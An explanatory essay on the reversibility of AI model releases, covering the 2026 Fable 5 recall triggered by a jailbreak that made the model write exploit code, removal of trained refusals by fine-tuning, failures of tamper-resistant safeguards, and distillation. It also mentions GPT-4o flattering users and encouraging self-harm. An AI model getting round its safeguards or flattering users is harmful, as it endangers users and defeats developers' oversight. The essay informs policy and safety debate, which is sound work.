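# Whether the release of a highly capable AI system can be reversed

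## What a release makes public, and what reversing it would mean

Releasing an AI model means letting people outside the organisation that built it use the model, copy it or see what it has done. With each new model, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta choose whether to keep it to themselves, offer it to a few partners, sell access to the public, or put the model itself on the internet for anyone to download. They can reverse some of these steps but not others, partly because of how the technology works and partly because of what other people do once they know what the model can do.

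A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers. During training, the developer runs large amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and whoever has them can run the model and modify it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Anyone who downloads them can run a copy of the model with the right hardware, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the graphics processors at $200,000 or more. Most individuals can't afford that, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts at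 hundreds of millions of dollars.

A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a partner. Users send requests through an account or an app and receive answers, but the weights stay on the servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", which is usually wrong because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, most developers of open-weight models do not release the training code or data, and some, including Meta, attach licences that restrict what users may do.

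Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are in the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse requests such as help with a biological weapon. Others are on the server that runs the model, where the developer can filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, and ban accounts that break the rules. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals, and can remove them with fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples.

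### Five things that can become public

"Release" covers several things that can become public separately. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness as a matter of degree along many dimensions, including source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. For the question of reversal, it helps to distinguish what outsiders may obtain: knowledge that a capability exists, knowledge of how the developer achieved it, the model's outputs, access to the model, or its weights.

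The least a developer can give away is existence knowledge, which is knowing that someone has achieved a capability without knowing how. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not disclose their methods, the algorithms involved, or the exact dates of discovery. This is an example of withholding, which means keeping a finished model, or a finding made with it, from the public.

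Even so, the announcement publicly revealed a good deal about how to search for the weaknesses. They are in the underlying mathematics, so the search need not involve looking for software bugs. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, the newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, so those can be ruled out too. And AI models that existed in 2026 were good enough to help find them. Some of this was public earlier, because the US government referred to the discoveries on December 2, when it urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. It is hard to warn defenders publicly without also telling attackers that there is something to look for.

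Knowledge of how the developer did it, including the training techniques, the code, and the way researchers set the model to work on a problem, is separate, and fewer people can use it. The people who matter here are rival developers and well-equipped researchers, who may get it from a published paper or from a colleague who used to work for the developer. Bostrom says the movement of staff and interns is an important way ideas spread. One group's use of an algorithm doesn't limit another's. But Bostrom also observes that copying an idea and putting it into practice takes time and effort, so its originator can stay ahead for a while even after publishing everything.

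A developer can publish a model's outputs without releasing the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not released the model that wrote them. Readers now have the manuscripts and can use them without AI. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved*, 2026). This warned people not to rely on those three, but it did not delete the copies they had already saved. Withdrawing a correct proof would accomplish even less, since a mathematician who has understood the argument can write it out again from memory. Outputs can also be used for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A large enough set of answers can pass on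 part of the ability that produced them.

Access is permission to use a model that stays on someone else's servers. The user has only that permission and the answers the model has already given. Bengio and colleagues give examples of different levels of access. Users of the image generator Midjourney v7 can reach it only through a particular application. Programmers can build Anthropic's Claude 4 into their own software by sending it requests in code, and customers of OpenAI's GPT-5 can also fine-tune it, still on OpenAI's terms. In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a few chosen users and widens it over time. In a recall, the developer withdraws access after release.

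How many people can use a model in practice depends on more than whether it has been released, so Solaiman and colleagues separate availability from accessibility. A well-designed chat window lets millions of people with no technical training use a hosted model, including some with bad intentions, while a large open-weight model may be of no use to a university group that cannot pay for the processors.

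Releasing the weights gives away the most, because anyone who holds them no longer needs the developer. Once the weights are published, people who download them can pass copies on to others, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Weights can also become public without the developer deciding to publish them. In a submission to the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on the dangers of AI smarter than humans, pointed to the leak of Meta's LLaMA-1 and a later leak at the French developer Mistral.

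Permanence is part of the attraction for honest users. A hospital or laboratory that runs its own copy of a model knows that nobody will alter or discontinue it. Developers who publish a model's weights usually keep the training data and code private, so other people may be able to run the model but not rebuild it.

### Three senses of "reversed"

Suppose a developer offers a hosted model that turns out to be very good at finding software flaws, then switches it off after a month of reported break-ins. Has the developer reversed the release?

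1. Nobody can use this model any more. Here the answer is yes, provided that the weights never left the developer's servers. Had the developer published them, every copy would have to go, including those on private machines that no one else knows about.

2. Nobody can do what the model made possible. Switching off one model achieves this only if no other model and no human expert can find the same flaws, and if none of the former users has kept a list of what the model found for them.

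3. The effects already caused are undone. Data that thieves copied during that month stay copied. So do the benefits: a company that repaired its software with the model's help keeps the repair, and nobody would want that back.

One of these outcomes can happen without the others. If OpenAI deleted its mathematics model, its correct proofs would still be valid. A capability can also lose its value while every copy of the model survives, because the target has changed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Once they do, an attack on the older cryptography will be useless against those systems, but it will still work against anyone who has not moved.

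### The containment argument

Recall of a hosted model deals with the model. Whether it also keeps the capability out of other hands is the subject of an argument that turns up in several forms in debates about AI and security. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Nobody can withdraw existence knowledge once it is public.
2. Existence knowledge makes others likelier to try for the same capability, and quicker to succeed.
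3. Enough others have the means to succeed.
4. So the capability arrives anyway, and withholding or recall buys time at most.

Premise 1 follows from what it means to know something, so it is hardly an empirical claim. A company that deletes a file cannot make the people who read it forget what they learned. The premise applies only once the fact is public, and an announcement without proof leaves room for doubt. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and each could be true of one capability and false of another.

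*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the standard source for premise 2, catalogues the ways in which true information can do harm. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough because a capable developer can work out the details. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. An adversary has a vast number of avenues to explore, and news of a success reduces that number. Bostrom adds that a visible attempt at concealment can have the same effect, since it suggests that the secret is worth having. He describes how these harms can arise, but he says only that a mere demonstration "sometimes" helps, and he expressly leaves open how common or serious such harms are.

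Premise 3 depends on the price of computing and the techniques available. MIRI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a model of given ability halves about every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth after two years. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones in a few months. These figures concern the general ability of models, but a particular finding may also require rare expertise or considerable luck.

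The December announcement bears more directly on premise 3. Two companies separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which looks like independent discovery (reaching the same result without help from whoever reached it first). If that happens often, premise 2 is hardly necessary to the argument, because others will make the same discoveries without anyone telling them it can be done. But the companies have not published when each made its discoveries or whether the weaknesses were the same. They are also two of the best-equipped AI developers in the world, so their success is weak evidence of how soon the tenth-best could follow.

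The word "anyway" in step 4 adds the assumptions that some of those with the means also want the capability, and that nothing stops them. The phrase "at most" leaves out the length of the capability lag, the time between one group of models reaching a level of ability and another group reaching it. That length matters to anyone making a decision, but the argument is equally valid whether it is a few weeks or ten years.

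People who accept much of this reasoning have nevertheless drawn three quite different conclusions from it.

MIRI told the NTIA that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, since anyone, however malicious or careless, can then use them. It concluded that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Shafi Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company selling encryption products, therefore opposes slowing the research that produces dangerous findings, though she supports care in disclosing them.

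Delay is useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months and treated that lag as the time defenders have before a capability becomes available without safeguards. The institute therefore backed official advice to strengthen basic security and adopt AI-assisted defences.

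The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because MIRI was writing about weights, Goldwasser about mathematical research, and AISI about the gap between two groups of models. Anthropic and OpenAI acted on parts of all three in December, when they withheld their findings, cited Goldwasser to argue against slowing research, and gave defenders' need for time as a reason to look for weaknesses early.

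Premise 3 is still disputed. MIRI expected the weights of powerful models to become widely available "especially in the absence of regulation", which implies that governments can influence how many others are capable. Goldwasser was thinking of adversaries who would continue regardless of what legitimate researchers did. A rule that binds every developer in one country would lengthen the lag considerably if the nearest rivals are in that country, but hardly at all if they are elsewhere.

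## What can be taken back: hosted access and published weights

The clearest test of a recall so far came in June 2026, when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their launch. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening, and the public one became available again 19 days later. Nobody has been able to withdraw a model in this way once its weights are on the internet, though developers and researchers have tried several ways of making such a release less final.

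### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos is Anthropic's name for a class of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, the company at first judged the model too dangerous to release, and in early 2026 it let only selected organisations use it. On June 9 Anthropic launched two products that share one underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with Anthropic's strongest safeguards to date. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

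Users can sometimes get past such safeguards by wording their requests in unusual ways, which is known as jailbreaking. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls on both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

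The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Americans could in principle have kept using Fable 5, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of them.

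The government cited national security. According to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them maliciously. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It did not think this justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

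On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners, which Bove put at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work than before. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

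It is hard to judge how much safer this made Fable 5. Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong, which suggests that little needed repair. The changes in Anthropic's dealings with the government may last longer. The company promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and quicker warning of serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because there was no agreed standard for deciding when one is serious enough to act on.

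### Was it legal?

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or passes them to foreigners. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two powers behind the letter. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

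The firm questioned how the department had used both. Earlier American rules had covered a model's weights or source code, but not the model itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that using software on someone else's server is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that authority. And the rules on military intelligence apply to particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreigners.

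Commerce has fairly regularly sent private letters of this kind to American exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, but never one so broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government did not publish this one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have it set aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

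Fable 5's customers received only its answers, not the model itself. That is why, under the older opinions, their access would not count as an export, and why Anthropic could end it in an evening. Commerce would have a stronger legal basis for requiring a licence for weights, but a requirement imposed three days after their publication would be of little use.

### What the recall achieved

The recall worked as a way to stop people from using a particular model. It reached the copies that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered through their cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. It was also blunt, since partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost it for two weeks because of a jailbreak in a different product.

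The controls did much less to stop people from doing what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. When Anthropic gave the same task to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model the company tried could write the exploit code, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.8 was on sale throughout. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had no effect on Kimi, which comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that had published the weights of its earlier K2.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it went through the evidence with the government and Amazon, and the government then lifted the controls.

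Officials may have been worried about more than the flaws in Amazon's report. If one jailbreak could get past the safeguards, another might open up the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If that is right, then for two and a half weeks the recall kept a rare capability away from any attacker who might have found such a jailbreak, though nobody is known to have found one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request makes sense given the reasoning about capability lag, because holding back one company's model achieves little if its nearest rival is about to sell something similar.

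Customers kept the programs and analyses that Fable 5 had produced for them in three days, Amazon kept its list of flaws, and anyone who had saved enough answers could use them for distillation. Anthropic could search old conversations for signs of misuse because it had made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5. Such searches help to find harm and warn victims, but attackers keep the answers they received.

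Existence knowledge grew after June 12. Until then, the public had only Anthropic's word that the model was powerful and its safeguards strong. Afterwards everyone knew that someone had got past the safeguards in at least one respect, and that the US government took this seriously enough to shut off a product on a Friday evening. The government had kept its letter private, but hundreds of millions of users could see that the product had been withdrawn, and Anthropic described the jailbreak in outline to defend itself. Some observers thought that Anthropic had brought this on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

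The recall was easy to reverse. Anthropic still had the weights, so it mostly needed permission to restore Fable 5, and the product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two successors. An earlier, less publicized case was similar. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. If that model had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could not have restored an earlier version on all those machines.

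### Where a published file goes

A newly published model is a set of files on one or two web pages, which the developer can delete. Halting downloads slows the model's spread but cannot undo the release, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

Once someone downloads a model's published weights, the developer can no longer monitor use of that copy or ban accounts to stop it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list other controls the developer loses over the copy: limiting how fast anyone sends requests, investigating abuse, updating the safeguards and discontinuing the model. Some developers publish a filter with the weights to screen requests and answers. Honest users may well run it, but someone with bad intentions will leave it out.

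Next, a downloader may put a copy, called a mirror, on another website or a file-sharing network. Deleting the original page then makes little difference. The developer has to find each mirror and persuade its host to remove it, and a host in another country may have no reason to comply. Copies also tend to become separated from the terms of use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that restrictions on the original model often fail to carry over when people upload modified versions.

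Once people start modifying a published model, the developer no longer knows what versions are in circulation. People compress a model so that it runs on cheaper machines, merge it with another, or train it further for a language or a trade. Most of these changes are useful, but some people remove the trained refusals, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models altered specifically to do this. Removing refusals takes some skill, but only one person needs to have it, because everyone else can download the result. Toh and Jain point out that people are then using a different file from the one the developer tested, so the developer's safety tests are not reliable evidence about modified versions. If the developer finds a fault and publishes a corrected version, it reaches only those who choose to install it.

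Taking down websites cannot remove copies of the weights from private machines. Nobody has a list of those machines, so the developer could not tell whether an attempted recall had succeeded.

### A model can improve after its release

Published weights don't change, but people find ways to do more with them. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers use after a model's initial training. They may train the model further for a particular kind of task, or let it use more computing power on each answer to work through intermediate steps. Using more computing power per answer has brought especially large gains in mathematics, software and science. People who hold the weights can do both without asking the developer. They can also connect the model to a search engine, or build it into an agent, a program in which the model plans a task,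 uses tools and checks its own work over many steps.

Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what a model does in ordinary tests and what people can get it to do with modest extra work. A little fine-tuning and longer reasoning have raised some models' scores well above those their developers advertised. Nobody really knows how large the gap is for open-weight models in general.

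This makes publishing weights a harder decision than selling access. Anthropic could judge Fable 5 by how it behaved that month, and change the safeguards when it learned something new. A developer publishing weights has to judge what the model might do in two years, when other people may be running it with tools that do not yet exist. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to assess the most that a well-funded group could extract from the weights by training them further, and to set a lower limit on dangerous ability than they would for a hosted model. As of early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous it could become. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within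 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

This growth has limits. Better tools will not make a small model from 2023 rival Fable 5, and a user who wants a more capable model will usually download a newer one. But the safeguards inside published weights stay fixed while people develop better methods for removing them.

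### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If nobody can take back a published model, a developer can at least try to publish one that would not need to be taken back. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material, before training, from the text that models learn most of their knowledge from. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge in the weights, where later training can bring it out, whereas someone trying to misuse a model that never learned the material would have to get it from another source.

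O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the whole collection. For the others, a program searched every document for terms connected with dangerous biology and flagged any document that contained at least two. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8 to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

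The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are harmless but close to the dangerous subject. When the models could not compare a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might, for 10,000 steps and on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The models still resisted. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

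O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much protection, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can run many more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training data. The research dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous one would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much the need for such data would slow down a determined group.

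A bigger weakness is that a model can use information it did not learn in training if someone supplies it. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. An attacker with the right papers, or a search tool that finds them, could therefore get round the filter. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but no combination of defences stopped someone who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers also tried teaching the models false facts about the subject, but this did not work and sometimes made matters worse.

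The models in the study were small and weak by the standards of their day, and had not been trained as chatbots or agents. Results elsewhere are mixed. As Casper and colleagues read the evidence, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and does little about narrower topics or general habits such as abusive language. One attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge to find a flaw. Filtering may therefore be unable to remove the ability that led to the June recall without also ruining the model's ability to program.

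### Tamper-resistant training, licences and takedowns

Other researchers work on the finished model through tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make its safeguards survive further training by someone other than the developer. Papers proposing such methods often report that they withstand thousands of training examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers try to break them, the best have lasted several hundred steps, and that the sturdier ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. Each lost its safeguards to at least one form of tampering while keeping most of its ability. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to increase the resources this takes,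 which are currently small.

A developer could keep the ability to recall a released model by holding some of its layers on a server, tying it to approved hardware, or encrypting it so that it runs only with the developer's help. But users then could not run the model independently, which was the point of open weights. The encryption is also far from ready, as it can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion.

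Licences work on people who have something to lose. A large company will usually obey the terms because it has lawyers, customers and a reputation. Researchers are developing ways to show that one model descends from another, which would help a developer prove a breach. A licence will not deter a criminal, and someone who downloads a third-hand copy may never have seen the terms.

In 2023 Meta tried to control its first LLaMA models with a licence and then with takedown requests. In February it offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies and some did, but others stayed in circulation. That July Meta published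 the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leaked models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights, are now outdated, but the leak shows a weakness in sharing weights with a select group, because a single recipient can make them public.

Takedowns may still be worthwhile because they can keep a dangerous model away from casual users, who will not look for a mirror. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers who withdraw a harmful model also offer a safer one, so that the harmful model becomes obsolete sooner. This could work well on people who merely want a good model, but it would have no effect on those who want the harmful one.

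### The benefits of a model that nobody can withdraw

The June recall also gave people a reason to prefer open weights. Businesses that had begun to build on Fable 5 lost it on a Friday evening, without notice, because of a letter addressed to another company. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers would have been able to keep working. Users outside the United States had a stronger reason to prefer open weights, since the order was aimed at them.

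Tse and colleagues give further reasons for wanting one's own copy. It can run without a reliable internet connection, and sensitive data can stay on site. People can adapt it to languages and professions that large developers neglect. Security teams can use it to investigate a break-in without depending on a few providers. Casper and colleagues note that the publication of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in early 2025, also let independent researchers study the safety of such a model by examining its internals. Their experiments can be repeated as long as somebody keeps the file, whereas an experiment on a hosted model may become impossible to repeat once its provider retires it.

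Anyone with the power to withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw one they find inconvenient. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Trump administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled the company out. No public evidence settles whether it had. Either way, people who distrust governments or large companies have a reason to want some capable models that neither can withdraw, and that reason becomes stronger as recalls become more effective.

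### Closed models can be opened later

Tse and colleagues write that the developer of a closed model can publish its weights at any time, but nobody can close a model that is already public. This view does not come from opponents of open release, since their framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own leading models.

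A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are published, which is an obvious reason to wait when in doubt. Waiting does not guarantee that the model stays closed, because theft or a leak can release the weights against the developer's wishes. No comparable event can make published weights private again. A published model can become obsolete, and people may stop using it, but that depends on what else is available.

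Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access on its own servers, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If the partners had found something alarming, Z.AI could have stopped the release, but once the weights were public, it could only have asked people to delete their copies.

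## How knowing that something can be done helps others do it

According to premise 2 of the containment argument, knowing that a capability is possible makes others more likely to pursue it and quicker to succeed. News of a success can convince a rival that a project is worth funding and can keep its researchers from giving up too soon. Whatever the developer shows or sells also gives hints about how it works. A fourth channel, distillation, requires more than knowing that the capability exists, because a rival must collect the model's answers to train its own model on them.

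### Deciding to start

Suppose a company is considering building a model that finds flaws in industrial control software. The attempt would cost 20 and success would be worth 100. The project's expected value is the chance of success times 100, so it exceeds the cost only if that chance is above 20%. The company should not start if the chance is 10%, which gives an expected value of 10, but should start if it is 90%, which gives 90.

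A rival's announcement could raise the company's confidence that it can build such a model from 10% to 90% if its doubts were mostly about whether the model was possible at all. If its engineers saw a one-in-nine chance that the model was possible, and a 90% chance that they could build it if so, their overall estimate would be 10%. The announcement would show them that it was possible, raising their estimate to 90%.

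The same news would not move a weaker company whose engineers have only a 15% chance even if the thing is possible, because 15% is still below the 20% it needs to start. It also would not matter to a company that already put its overall odds at 30%, because that company would have started anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a similar pattern for published research, which helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. A bare announcement gives people less to work with than a paper does, so they need more skill to benefit from it.

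News that something has been done can also reduce the value of doing it again. The second person to prove a theorem gets little credit. If coming second is worth 20 instead of 100, a 90% chance of success is worth only 18, and a mathematician would do better to work on something else. But a criminal who wants to break into a bank doesn't care who worked out how to do it first.

Sometimes the facts are already public, and a success only makes people take them seriously. Bostrom, who also describes data and idea hazards, calls this an attention hazard, where pointing to known facts is enough to increase the risk. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

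In 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably as they get bigger and train on more text. Google and Meta could read this research and had the money and staff to act on it, but they made chatbots an urgent priority only after ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022. ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot, so it probably raised these companies' estimate of how valuable one would be more than their estimate of their chances of building one.

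### Not giving up too early

Suppose a researcher is looking for a method that she thinks has a 50% chance of existing. If it exists, each month of work has a 10% chance of finding it. Success is worth 100 and a month's work costs 4. Her first month has a 5% chance of success, which is worth 5, so it makes sense to begin. But each month without a result is some evidence that the method doesn't exist. After four such months, she should put the probability that it exists at just under 40%. Another month is then worth slightly less than it costs, so she stops. If the method did exist, she had only a 34% chance of finding it before stopping.

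A second researcher, equally able, has heard that somebody has found the method. Her chance of finding it is 10% every month, however long she has been trying, so another month is always worth 10 and she keeps going. She has a 92% chance of succeeding within two years. But she knows only that the method exists, not how to find it, so she may begin to suspect that she isn't good enough or that her approach is wrong, in which case the 10% was too optimistic.

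Knowing that something can be done may tell a researcher which way to look. Mathematicians working on an open conjecture have to divide their time between trying to prove it and trying to disprove it. Once they hear that it is false, they can spend all their time on disproving it. If a result is dangerous, the knowledge that it can be achieved is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, a general idea that creates a risk when it spreads, even without the details.

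News of success also tells people which of many problems are worth attempting. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that OpenAI's mathematics model solved under 10% of the problems it was given. A rival with an equally good model who knew which problems the model could solve could skip the rest. If every attempt costs the same, the rival would spend less than a tenth as much.

### Hints from prices, speed, scores and demonstrations

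If a company sells access to a model without taking a loss, the price is an upper limit on what an answer costs to produce, which in turn limits how big the model can be. Speed also helps narrow down the size. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware has to read the weights the model uses from memory. Fast output therefore suggests that the model either uses few weights per token or runs on a lot of expensive hardware.

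Test scores can hint at how a model was trained. If a new model is much better at mathematics and programming but writes essays about as well as the old one, its developer may have trained it on problems whose answers a computer can check. A demonstration can reveal more. For instance, a long pause before each answer suggests that the model is working through intermediate steps.

Prices, published scores and demonstrations can all mislead, because companies sell at a loss to win customers, choose which scores to publish, and rehearse demonstrations. But a rival can combine several weak hints and test the resulting guess for itself. Outsiders did much the same in 2008, when they worked out a flaw in the internet's domain-name system before its discoverer had planned to publish the details. Bostrom adds older methods that firms use on one another, such as watching how a competitor makes and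 markets its goods, taking its products apart, and hiring its employees.

Hints fall somewhere between idea hazards and data hazards. The more exact they are, the less the rival has to work out.

### What a model's answers teach a rival

To distil a hosted model, a company writes or generates many questions, sends them through ordinary accounts and saves the answers. It then fine-tunes its own model to give similar answers. If the answers include reasoning, the second model can learn how to break a problem into parts, check a result and go back after a mistake. This is a data hazard because the company needs the answers themselves, and a general description of them would not be enough.

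When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it measured how much another model gains from training on R1's solutions. It fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions produced with R1's help. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions, solved 47%. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning, but a rival copying a hosted model may see only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

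A company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, still needs a decent model to start from and the computing power to train it. Distillation works best on the kinds of questions the company thought to ask. It helps the company catch up with the stronger model, but it isn't enough to surpass it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI complained to a US congressional committee about DeepSeek that month. If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, its checks on new accounts failed to stop someone from collecting Claude's answers on a large scale, in breach of its terms.

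The accusations don't establish how much of the three companies' progress came from Claude. Finding out would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the companies have the material to do that. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples in DeepSeek's own distillation experiment a year earlier. A smaller set can still be valuable if its questions are well chosen. Anthropic competes with all three companies and has campaigned for tighter controls on selling chips to China, so it has an interest in people believing that Chinese progress depends on American models.

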